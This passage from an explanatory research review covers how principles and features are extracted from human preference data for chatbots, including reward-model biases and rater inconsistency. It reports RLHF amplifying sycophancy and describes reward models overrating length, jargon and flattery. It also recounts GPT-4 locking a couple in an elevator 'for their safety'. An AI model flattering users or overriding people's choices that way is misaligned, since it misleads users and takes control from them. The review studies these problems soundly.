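| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Many small trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With the original principles, the language-model judge and the majority vote agreed on 73.4 percent of the pairs. Given their accuracies, they would have agreed on 53 percent if their errors were unrelated, so the observed rate is about midway between that and perfect agreement.

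Clifford and colleagues argue that the judge's higher accuracy partly reflects its own preferences, which it uses to settle conflicts and fill gaps in the list of principles. The AlpacaEval result supports this, since GPT-4o did well there without any principles. The comparison of executors doesn't include a judge without a constitution, so it can't show how much of the 64.5 percent comes from the principles.

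The choice of executor also affects the form of the recovered policy. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote among d principles, where d is odd. For 29 principles, that is 16,384 endpoints. A tree small enough to read therefore tends to follow a few principles in order of priority. With the refined principles, the single tree and the priority vote agreed on 95.5 percent of pairs. A researcher who extracts a small tree may conclude that people stop at the first decisive consideration, as magistrates do in the matching heuristic, even if people weigh every consideration.

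### What refinement improves

To refine the principles, Clifford and colleagues tested candidates on a small sample and dropped the weak ones. They then had the discoverer rewrite mediocre principles after seeing pairs where each principle had succeeded and pairs where it had failed. Kostolansky and Manyika, in *Iterative Interactive Inverse Constitutional AI*, had also started with an initial list of principles and revised them repeatedly.

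Refinement raised the majority vote's accuracy by about four percentage points. It raised the language-model judge's accuracy by only one point, which is within the margin of error, presumably because the judge had already been compensating for the flaws in the original list.

The greater agreement between executors is harder to interpret because refinement also made the principles broader. On AlpacaEval, the average principle applied to about 12 percent of the training pairs before refinement and 47 percent after. One refined principle is to prefer "the most correct and complete essential information, unless excessive detail obscures accuracy." Applying it is close to deciding which answer is better overall. If many principles are this broad, the annotator's votes and the judge's verdict may agree because both reflect a language model's general assessment of quality. In that case, the higher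 agreement would not mean that the list describes people's preferences better.

### The same words, different readers

The annotator's votes also depend on how it interprets the principles. Clifford and colleagues took ten original principles from each model's output and had all six models apply all 60. When two models both considered a principle applicable, they voted for the same answer 72.2 percent of the time. Agreement was 73.0 percent for refined principles, so the rewriting hardly helped.

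When a model applied the same principles again, it matched its own earlier votes only 80.5 percent of the time, even on a setting meant to minimize randomness. Most of the disagreement between models therefore resembles a single model's inconsistency. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowered the average. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed with each other on 79.9 percent of votes, almost as often as the average model agreed with itself.

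The choice of model to apply a constitution can still matter a great deal. When Findeis and colleagues reversed the AlpacaEval choices and gave both models the same constitutions, GPT-4o matched 66.4 percent of the reversed choices and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 39.5 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo evidently couldn't apply principles that went against its own preferences.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to interpreting laws. In its example, GPT-4 operates an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids harming people or letting them come to harm. GPT-4 was told that a deadly virus had led to a lockdown and that a couple wanted to go to the lobby. It locked them in the elevator for their own safety. When told that some time had passed, it let them out because keeping them confined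 might do more harm than good. The model applied the same law both times, but its view of what counted as harm had changed.

Using 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations, He and colleagues tried rewriting ambiguous rules and telling models which method of interpretation to use. Both made a panel of models more consistent in judging whether an answer complied with a rule. Consistency is not enough to recover a norm, though, because the models could all settle on a reading that the original annotators never had in mind. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends supplementing principles with human decisions on example cases from varied cultures and contexts. These decisions would tie the principles' wording to people's judgments, at least for situations similar to the examples.

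### Different constitutions with the same score

Clifford and colleagues also had DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini each derive a constitution from the same PRISM choices. The language-model judge predicted 65.7 percent of held-out choices with DeepSeek's constitution and 66.0 percent with GPT-4o mini's. DeepSeek's leading principles included understanding the user's concern, focusing on personal relationships and staying in character. GPT-4o mini's included inviting the user to elaborate, giving practical advice about cash flow and avoiding any mention of failed recipes.

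We can't tell from equal accuracy which list, if either, matches the annotators' own criteria, as with the rival rules for magistrates' bail decisions. Both lists could be partly right, since many people with different standards made the choices.

The equal scores are partly due to the language-model judge. When a majority vote of the principles alone replaced the judge, DeepSeek's constitution scored 65.2 percent and GPT-4o mini's scored 60.8 percent. DeepSeek's constitution may therefore contain more information about the choices, and the judge's own preferences may have hidden the difference.

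### Reasons from annotators and from debate

Even a single choice between two answers can have more than one explanation. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who told a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers politely asked what this meant, and the annotator preferred the longer one. A model might infer a preference for detail, but the annotator wrote that the shorter answer seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English.

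Bell and colleagues therefore derive principles from annotators' written reasons. These reasons can be mistaken, as the shoppers' explanations for choosing stockings were, but they come from the people who made the choices. In a survey of 51 people, 41 preferred the resulting constitution to one from the original method for their own use. However, half of its principles came from people's general descriptions of how AI should behave, not from the written reasons. Participants often cited safety, ethics and fairness, which appear far more often in these descriptions than in the written reasons. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, they showed little preference between the two methods. The survey therefore doesn't show that using written reasons recovers annotators' criteria better than the original method does.

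Most preference data doesn't include people's reasons. In *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar et al., 2026), a language model plays several characters who debate why a person might have preferred one answer. The method then derives principles from the competing explanations, and either a language model or a decision tree applies them. On two datasets of preferences about creative work, the method predicted choices better on average than earlier principle-based methods.

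In the "flurk" example, a debate could have raised tone as an alternative explanation to detail, which would help if the model's first guess was wrong. But every explanation comes from the model, and the choices alone may not be enough to tell which is right. Kingslin and colleagues also report that language models preferred the resulting constitutions, but this does not replace asking the people who made the choices.

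### Constitutions as summaries and audits

Findeis and colleagues defend constitutions as short, editable summaries of a dataset, and do not claim to recover anyone's reasoning. They acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, and their software warns against misinterpretation whenever it generates a constitution. On the original AlpacaEval choices, a small reward model trained on the same few examples scored 69.2 percent, about the same as GPT-4o with a constitution. The constitution is easier to correct, because a developer can read its five principles and delete a bad one, which isn't possible with the reward model's millions of weights.

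They also propose using constitutions to audit preference data. Half of the constitutions for the original AlpacaEval choices contained a principle favoring verbose or redundant answers. Probably no annotator followed such a rule deliberately, but a model trained on the data could still learn it. An auditor who finds the pattern can remove some of the examples or collect others to balance them, without deciding whether the pattern is a norm, a proxy or an artifact. A constitution that shows no bias is much less informative, because the method can easily miss biases that affect only a small part of the data.

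This is a good argument because it concerns what a model could learn from the data rather than what the annotators had in mind. Clifford and colleagues add that developers could look for pairs on which executors or annotators disagree and have people review them before training.

An audit still depends on how the annotator reads the principles. Findeis and colleagues tested a rule that prefers the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" on 5,115 pairs from Chatbot Arena. The annotator found the rule relevant to 97.1 percent of them, and its votes matched people's choices 57.1 percent of the time. It is unlikely that nearly every pair contained an overly long answer. The instructions told the annotator to vote even when unsure and not to declare ties, so it probably picked the longer answer in each pair. If so, the result shows that people chose the longer answer somewhat more often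 than the shorter one, but doesn't show that they rewarded padding.

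## What crowd ratings of chatbot answers reward

When a language model proposes principles to explain people's choices, it can miss some of the habits behind them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead drew their candidate criteria from the answers. Their method first finds how paired answers tend to differ, then checks which differences predict people's choices. They applied it to seven preference datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems.

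### From two answers to a few features

The method has five steps.

1. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that reflects its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other leaves a numerical record of how the two answers differ.
2. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. This one has 32 features to rebuild with but can use only about four for a typical pair, which is what makes it sparse. The limit pushes each feature to stand for one recurring difference.
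3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes in a few words what sets the answers apart. It does this five times with different pairs.
4. A smaller model reads 300 other pairs and judges, from the description alone, which answer has more of the feature. The researchers keep the description whose judgments correlate best with the feature's actual values, and drop the feature if even that correlation is not statistically significant.
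5. A regression estimates how each remaining feature relates to people's choices when the difference in length is held fixed.

The autoencoder rebuilds the difference between two answers as

z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Each d is a feature, a fixed pattern of 1,536 numbers that the network has learned, and each z is the strength of that feature in the pair. Most zs are zero. For the two answers about boiling an egg, one with just a time and the other with numbered steps and tips, the nonzero zs might be those for list formatting and level of detail. The sign of each z shows which answer has more of the feature.

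The regression in the last step is

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here σ turns any number into a probability, α is a constant, and ℓ is the difference in word count, with weight γ. The weight β shows how strongly the feature goes with being chosen when ℓ stays the same. Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate, which is the difference between how often answer A wins when it has more of the feature and how often it wins when B has more. On Chatbot Arena, the change for headings, lists and bold text is +19 percentage points. Because the researchers shuffled the order of the answers, this means the more formatted answer wins about 59.5 percent of pairs that differ in formatting, after allowing for length.

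### What a dataset can measure and what its raters express

If both answers in every pair give secular advice, researchers can't tell from the data whether people would have preferred traditional advice. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish measurable preferences, the features that vary between paired answers, from expressed preferences, the features that predict which answer people chose. Only the last step of their method uses people's choices, so researchers can check what a dataset can measure before paying anyone to rate it.

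PRISM and Community Alignment show how much this matters. Both gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment had a single model write four answers with "diverse values," and these differed in content, for example in whether they recommended luxury or budget options. Rules distilled from PRISM would therefore cover evasive answers far more than luxury, even if the same people had rated both datasets.

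The table gives some of the expressed preferences, as changes in win rate in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature that raises the win rate | Feature that lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Engaging with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | An informative answer of several sentences (+44) | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14) |
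| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31) | A brief reply without substance (−12) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | A definitive answer instead of hedging (+9) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |

People favored direct answers and structured formatting in most of the datasets, but their other preferences often conflict across datasets. An informal tone helped on Chatbot Arena and hurt in PRISM, and flippant jokes helped on Reddit and hurt in HH-RLHF. The datasets also conflict over refusals, which may have as much to do with the setting as with the people. Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own requests and presumably want them fulfilled, whereas Anthropic collected HH-RLHF to train an assistant that was harmless as well as helpful. Developers often train on several such datasets at once, which can reward and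 penalize the same behavior.

Community Alignment shows that expressed preferences can be misleading. Answers that emphasized environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although 75 percent of the raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the question. Someone who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event was told to rent or buy secondhand, and a beginner who wanted to build a website was advised to choose a host that used renewable energy. Raters were probably penalizing these answers for missing the point of the question. But the size of the penalty also varied with raters' politics, so irrelevance may not fully explain it. A reward model could learn the penalty and apply it to questions about climate change, where sustainability is relevant.

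### How far to trust the features

Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset to estimate how predictable the choices were. Averaged over five datasets, the reward models had an AUC of 0.766 and the sparse features 0.672. The features kept 93 percent of the reward model's advantage over chance on Chatbot Arena, but only 30 percent on HH-RLHF. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) suggests one reason for the poor result on HH-RLHF. It reports that stated features such as length, refusal and toxicity had weak effects on choices in that dataset individually but mattered in combination, which a simple weighted sum of features misses.

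A second check used explanations that some Community Alignment raters had written for their choices. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features active in each pair and found that 60.4 percent mentioned at least one, compared with 33.3 percent for randomly selected inactive features. The test was lenient, because the model was instructed to ignore whether the rater's like or dislike of a feature agreed with its effect on the win rate. For example, one rater loved the idea of an alternative lifestyle in a bohemian quarter, and this counted as a match for recommending out-of-the-way places, a feature that lowers the win rate by 7 points. The result is good evidence that raters notice the differences the method finds, but much weaker evidence that those differences explain their choices.

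The descriptions are the weakest part of the method. The average correlation between a feature's values and the judgments made from its description was 0.33, and with 300 pairs a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. In the Reddit data, for example, giving a "long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" raises the win rate by 29 points, while giving "detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lowers it by 10. These must be different features, but their descriptions don't make clear how they differ. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as a starting point and advise reading the examples behind them. Retraining with another random seed or another embedding model produced similar features on HH-RLHF, so the features are probably not accidents of a single run.

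The researchers also caution that the features may not affect people's choices. A feature may be only a proxy for something that does, as sustainability seems to be, and a reward model can learn it either way.

### Changing one feature at a time

An experiment can separate the features that sway people from mere proxies. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to have more of it, then rewrite the result to have less. Because both answers in a pair were rewrites, they differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair. Paid online workers judged the pairs for four of the features, and the researchers judged those for vagueness themselves because the questions were technical. Four reward models,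 all trained on the same large preference dataset, also scored the pairs.

People chose the longer answer in 33.7 percent of the pairs with a clear majority, but the reward models scored it higher in 60.1 percent. People chose the answer with more jargon in 20.9 percent, and the reward models scored it higher in 47.5 percent. Across the five features, the reward models' rankings differed from the human majority's on an average of 39.4 percent of pairs, and on more than half for jargon and vagueness. Some of this disagreement is noise in the human verdicts, since the three judges were often split.

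The result for length helps explain why people often choose longer answers in ordinary preference data. A longer answer usually contains more information. Here the instructions were to add length and change nothing else, and most people preferred the short version. Length in ordinary data is therefore probably a proxy for content, and the rule "prefer longer answers" would describe a reward model better than it describes people.

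With list structure, by contrast, people and reward models both chose the structured answer in nearly nine pairs out of ten. (The study's appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing lists should be. This is presumably a copying error, but it is worth checking before anyone relies on the figure.) Some raters also give structure as a reason for their choice. One in Community Alignment wrote that the list format made a planned bicycle route easier to read and understand. Formatting is thus the best candidate here for a criterion that people both respond to and accept, although Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of Community Alignment raters prefer paragraphs to lists.

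### Where the exaggeration comes from

Some imbalances in the reward models' training data could have led to these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer was structured, people had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time. Across the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models turn slight imbalances in the data into strong preferences.

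A reward model may favor length even when its training labels don't. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of pairs. When half the pairs were swapped, the labels contained no information about anyone's preferences, yet one model's scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with length. A researcher who extracted rules from that model would find a preference for length that was only an artifact of training. Ordinary accuracy checks can also make it hard to notice corrupted labels early, since swapping 10 percent of them reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

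Researchers can also look for such habits inside a reward model by training a sparse autoencoder on its internal activity instead of on differences between answers. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applies this to a 7-billion-parameter model. Some features affected the score so strongly that the researchers could write bad answers that the model rated highly, although the features did not account for all differences in score. *SAFER* (2025) uses the same technique to find features related to safety, and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model so that each score can be traced to a few features. The features are useful for finding faults, but like TREPAN's trees, they describe the model and not the people it imitates.

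Training a chatbot to earn high scores can then strengthen a leaning further. The best-studied case is sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user believes even when it is false. It comes partly from the raters. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts, Sharma and colleagues found in existing preference data that people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views.

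Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens next. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each answer according to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

where r is the reward model's score and β is how hard the training pushes toward high scores (a different β from the one in the regression above). Suppose a chatbot endorses a user's false belief in 20 percent of its answers, and the reward model gives every endorsement one point more than every correction. The odds of an endorsement are 0.25 before training. With β = 1 they are multiplied by e, or about 2.72, which raises the share of endorsements to 40 percent. With β = 2 the share is 65 percent. The raters' leaning and the reward model are the same in both cases, so a chatbot's behavior is a poor guide to how strongly its raters favored agreement. If the chatbot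 almost never endorsed the belief to begin with, there would be little to amplify.

Reward models don't exaggerate every leaning. In the rewriting experiment, people chose the flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models did so slightly less often. Chatbots used as judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose it in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs. Replacing the human raters with these chatbots would have indicated a preference for flattery that they did not show in this experiment.

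### Whether the ratings are preferences at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings do not reflect stable preferences. This challenges the assumption made so far, that raters' choices are evidence of what they prefer. The paper draws on decades of survey research. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave almost random answers, as if they had no opinion but did not like to say so.

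Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds. A non-attitude is a response from someone with no view on the matter. A constructed preference is a view the rater forms on the spot from whatever seems salient, so it may change with the context. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, for example when the rater misreads it. Only the fourth kind, a genuine preference, is a view the rater actually holds, though perhaps not firmly.

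To tell them apart, the researchers propose four tests of consistency. A rater with a genuine preference should give similar ratings

- to the same item on different occasions,
- to the same content in different words,
- whichever answer comes first,
- and to different items that involve the same value.

The researchers applied the first two tests to existing data. In PRISM, where people scored answers from 0 to 100, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of the pairs. One person saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

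The researchers then classified 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the question and answer were exactly the same. They attributed 57 percent of these cases to non-attitudes and 32 percent to constructed preferences, based largely on whether the content seemed to give anyone a reason to care. PRISM participants compared several models' answers at a time, so they may have sensibly given the same greeting a low score beside a better answer and a high score beside a worse one, even though the scores look erratic on their own.

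The second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, raters' scores for the two requests differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. A person who knows little about reactors might easily take the second request for a question about efficiency, in which case the 0 would reflect a misunderstanding rather than an unstable view of harm.

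Inconsistency matters most if it skews the results in one direction, as it seemed to here. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the rest. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. But someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 can't be very inconsistent, so the scale could produce part of the link between consistency and higher scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

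They also accept that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer reflect stable preferences, and that a rater who chooses A over B in 75 percent of contexts has a real, if weak, preference. The argument is most convincing for the questions about values that matter most for recovering a norm. But passing the tests isn't enough, because they can't detect when two raters understand "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as emotionally supportive, if each applies their own meaning consistently. A rater who always picked the longer answer would also pass all four, even if they wouldn't defend that habit.

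Asking raters for reasons does not settle the matter either. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, and they noticed the swap only 9 percent of the time. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Participants could not look back at both answers, so some of the missed swaps may be due to poor memory for unfamiliar text. Some explanations also fitted the original choice, which suggests that those people still remembered what they had liked about it. Still, if raters can describe the merits of an answer they rejected, the match between written explanations and active features is weaker support for the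 features than the 60.4 percent suggests.

### Overruling the raters

The vote against refusals on Chatbot Arena is harder to dismiss. Movva and colleagues confirmed that in the pairs of answers where this feature was strongest, one answer refused a sexual, violent or otherwise objectionable request and the other complied, and that visitors almost always chose the one that complied. The visitors had asked for the material themselves, and many would presumably stand by their choice.

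The researchers reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the altered data. They tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark on which guessing would score 25 percent. Accuracy rose from 8.9 percent with the original choices to 46.2 percent, and the scores for other abilities did not change significantly. The experiment is good evidence that the method can trace an unwanted habit to particular examples. However, the researchers did not test a chatbot trained with the reward model.

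Recalculating Chatbot Arena's ratings with the reversed choices also moved 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the decision about refusals affects which chatbot ranks higher.

The researchers decided that these votes were mistakes, though nothing in the data marked them that way. The change improved the benchmark score because the people who built the benchmark had made a similar judgment. Many people would agree about most of the examples, but some are unclear. In one, a user asked for a mock interview with the only survivor of a plane crash, with hints that she had eaten the other passengers. One chatbot wrote it, and the other refused because the story implied harmful acts. The feature's effect on the win rate doesn't show whether the user was wrong to prefer the first, because that depends on how one judges dark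 humor.

A repair that looks purely technical involves the same kind of decision. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra examples in which the answer with more of one of five features, including jargon, length, list structure and flattery, always lost. These examples treated all five features as faults, which the raters had not done. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, but it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for list structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery, because the original models had not favored these two features more than people did.

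## How much of shared taste stated criteria leave out

Movva and colleagues extracted features from chatbot answers, but these features predicted people's choices less accurately than reward models did. Spangher and colleagues measured this kind of shortfall in seven fields: mathematics, software, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humor. They compared how well a model predicts people's judgments from whole texts with how well it predicts them from scores on stated criteria.

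The dataset contains 2.8 million texts, 42 prediction tasks and 317 million judgments that people made in ordinary life, not for a study. Some come from gatekeepers who accept or reject texts, such as conferences, and some from experts who select the best from a pool, such as prize juries. Others come from communities that vote for, follow or cite what they like. About 16 million of the judgments are individually recorded decisions, reviews or votes, and the rest are totals, such as the number of likes on a news outlet's tweets. These records avoid the artificiality of paid rating tasks, but they are imperfect evidence of taste because a much-cited paper, for example, has attracted attention but not necessarily approval.

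### Three nested models

For each task, the researchers trained three models, each given more information than the last. The table shows the models' results for upvotes on stories that Reddit users wrote in response to prompts.

| Model | What it receives | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Program model | Results of automatic checks, such as a measure of paragraphing and rising action | 0.609 |
| Stated-criteria model | Those results, plus a language model's scores on written criteria such as "no stumbles read aloud" | 0.665 |
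| Full model | The story itself, with or without the scores | 0.792 |

The articulability gap is the difference between the last two:

gap = AUC(full model) − AUC(stated-criteria model)

For story upvotes, the full model scores 0.792 and the stated-criteria model scores 0.665, where chance is 0.5. The gap of 0.127 is about 43 percent of the full model's improvement over chance, so the stated criteria miss that share of what the full model can predict.

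The models are nested in principle, because a program is one way of stating a criterion, and no description of a text can carry more information than the text. But in five tasks the program model scored higher than the first version of the stated-criteria model, which had all the same checks and more. Part of a gap can therefore come from a stated-criteria model that uses its information poorly.

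### Looking for criteria nobody has listed

A gap might just mean the researchers overlooked some criteria. To find more, they showed a language model texts with their outcomes and asked it to propose criteria, then showed it the texts that a model using those criteria got wrong and asked again. They also drew on 53,413 criteria from online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. For story upvotes, the search raised the AUC from 0.650 to 0.665, and the last three of its seven rounds added almost nothing.

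They estimated the value of the criteria still missing with capture-recapture, a technique that ecologists use to judge how many species they have yet to see. If most proposals in a new round have come up before, few are probably left. Let μ be the share of proposals in the final round that were new, and G the gain from the search so far. The remaining criteria should then add at most

G × μ ÷ (1 − μ)

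For stories, μ was 0.367 and G was 0.015, which gives 0.009. The formula assumes that the most valuable criteria tend to come up first, so the missing ones are worth no more than those already found.

The estimate has a mixed record. The researchers cut seven of their searches short at various points and checked whether later gains stayed within the estimate. The main text reports that they did at all 30 points, but the table in the appendix shows that they did at 18, with most of the failures in early rounds. In a harder test, the researchers added criteria from three published discovery methods, one of them based on sparse features. This raised the AUC for stories to 0.703, a gain of 0.038, where the estimate had allowed for 0.009. The gain exceeded the estimate in 10 of 13 tasks. At best, then, the estimate predicts how much more the same search would gain if it continued.

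Spangher and colleagues responded by first adding the other methods' criteria and then adding the estimate, which gives a ceiling of 0.712 for stated criteria on story upvotes. With ceilings calculated this way, stated criteria miss an average of 21 percent of predictable preference across the 13 tasks, down from 38 percent. Almost half of the apparent gap was due to criteria that a broader search could find or might still find.

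### Removing spurious features

The gap could also be too large because the full model takes shortcuts. Spangher and colleagues call a feature spurious if it predicts the outcome but reflects how a text was collected, selected or presented instead of how good it is. They used three kinds of test:

- They scrambled the words of each text. A criterion that supposedly measures pacing shouldn't still separate popular stories from unpopular ones after that.
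- They compared texts that share a suspect feature, such as length or topic, to see whether the criterion still predicts the outcome among them.
- They asked a language model whether the criterion concerns the quality of the work or the circumstances around it.

To check the tests, they added a footnote mark to 55 percent of popular jokes and 15 percent of the others, then wrote a criterion that detected the mark but had a legitimate-sounding name, "typographic closure after the punchline." The other tests exposed the criterion, but scrambling the words did not, because the criterion looked for the mark at the end of the text and scrambling moved it elsewhere.

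The researchers deleted spurious marks where they could. If a spurious feature was present in most of the texts, they compared only texts that shared it. For the remaining features, they estimated how much of the model's score the features could predict and subtracted that part. Doing this for 70 features lowered the full model's AUC on story upvotes from 0.792 to 0.737.

| Comparison for story upvotes | Stated criteria | Full model | Gap |
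|---|---|---|---|
| Before these adjustments | 0.665 | 0.792 | 0.127 |
| After subtracting spurious features from the full model | 0.665 | 0.737 | 0.072 |
| After raising stated criteria to their ceiling | 0.712 | 0.792 | 0.080 |
| After both | 0.712 | 0.737 | 0.025 |

The adjustment in the last row is probably too severe, because subtraction also removes real quality that correlates with a spurious feature, for example if better stories tend to be longer. When the researchers instead gave the spurious features to the stated-criteria model as well, its AUC rose only to about 0.69, which left the full model 0.10 ahead. Known shortcuts therefore don't explain the whole gap for stories, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how one adjusts for them.

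Whether some of the 70 features are spurious is also debatable. The most predictive were short, fragmented paragraphs, blank lines and the amount of dialogue punctuation. Readers might well like short paragraphs and say so, in which case the feature is part of their taste. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that statistics alone can't show whether a feature is spurious, because that depends on what one counts as quality.

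Other gaps are less secure. After subtraction, the full model stayed ahead of the stated criteria in only three of 13 tasks, which concerned story upvotes, paper citations, and public comments on proposed regulations. The margin in the last was only 0.005. The researchers consider the other ten tasks uninformative, not evidence against a gap, because subtraction is so strict. That is fair, but their claim of robust gaps in every field then has much less support than the number of tasks suggests.

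### Which judgments are easiest to state

Before these last adjustments, stated criteria missed an average of 39 percent of predictable preference in both peer review and creative writing. In humor, software, public comments, mathematics and press releases, they missed between 11 and 15 percent. Criteria such as misdirection before a reveal recovered about 85 percent of what the full model could predict about upvotes on jokes, although the researchers had expected humor to be among the hardest fields to articulate. Programs did much worse on humor, so its standards seem easy to state but hard to check automatically.

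Stated criteria captured expert selections best and community votes worst. In academic research, they recovered 64 percent of what the full model could predict about honors for papers, 61 percent for acceptance and 58 percent for citations. The contrast was sharper in fiction. Stated criteria recovered 57 percent for story upvotes, but there was no gap between them and the full model for an expert's annual list of the best very short stories. However, no model predicted that list well, and the full model's AUC was 0.593, so it had learned little that stated criteria could miss. Low predictability doesn't explain the general pattern, because the relative size of the gap was almost unrelated to how predictable the judgments were across all tasks.

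After seeing the results, the researchers also noticed that stated criteria missed 30 percent on average when people judged a composition for its own sake, such as a story or a paper, and 13 percent when they judged a response to a particular need, such as an answer to a programming question. This difference seems plausible, since a question partly determines what a good answer must do.

### When the models choose different texts

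Spangher and colleagues also tested how well the models choose, which a difference in AUC doesn't show. Each model picked one text from each of many groups in which people had favored some texts over others. The full model chose better in 13 of 16 tasks. On paper citations, its picks were right 17 percentage points more often. When the two models picked different papers, the full model picked the highly cited one 4.4 times as often as the other model did. The ratio was 2.1 for paper acceptance, 1.5 for story upvotes and 1.3 for papers that conferences chose for special presentations.

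Topic may explain much of the citation result. In another analysis, the researchers added to the stated-criteria model how often the most similar papers in the training data had been highly cited. This simple addition closed 46 percent of the gap without any new criteria. Used alone, it had an AUC of 0.739, compared with 0.627 for the stated criteria in that analysis. A paper on a fashionable subject gets more citations partly because more people work on that subject, whether or not they think the paper is better. The same kind of addition closed 12 percent of the gap for stories and none of it for jokes.

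The researchers also compared the models on generated texts. For each prompt, three language models wrote answers under six instructions, and the pool also included answers by people. The full model's top-ranked answer was on average at about the 70th percentile of the stated-criteria model's ranking, while the stated-criteria model's top-ranked answer was at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. For a prompt about a necromancer, the stated-criteria model preferred a scene with plenty of dialogue and escalating tension, while the full model preferred a quiet first-person account with no dialogue.

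Spangher and colleagues take the asymmetry as a sign that selecting texts by stated criteria misses unstated preferences. But no people rated these texts, so the ones the full model scored highest may not have been better. The full model can also detect most of what the criteria measure, so its top-scoring texts would tend to satisfy them anyway. The researchers didn't train a language model on either set of scores, which would directly test whether its writing drifts away from what people like.

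### Whether the gap is tacit knowledge

The researchers do not claim that the gap is tacit knowledge. They argue by ruling out other explanations, and several of their checks are useful. Improving the instructions for scoring each criterion added at most 0.05 to the AUC, and projecting the results to an ideal language model added at most 0.031. Other ways of combining the scores made no difference.

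Pooling audiences with different standards could account for the gap between stated criteria and the full model. For story upvotes, fitting separate models to different kinds of story hardly changed the gap. But pooling clearly mattered for posts that Reddit moderators removed. Across four communities devoted to longer posts, stated criteria had an AUC of 0.606 and the full model 0.889. Within one of them, a forum about books, stated criteria reached 0.837. Much of the pooled gap probably arose because the communities enforce different rules that people could state.

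Two annotators then compared texts with large and small gaps. They often described the large-gap texts as clearer, more novel or more likely to contain a twist. So people can name these qualities, even if they struggle to say exactly what makes a text clear or novel. New criteria based on the annotators' observations and other clues closed no more than 0.025 of the gap. Either the full model was responding to something else, or the language model that applied the criteria couldn't detect what the annotators had noticed.

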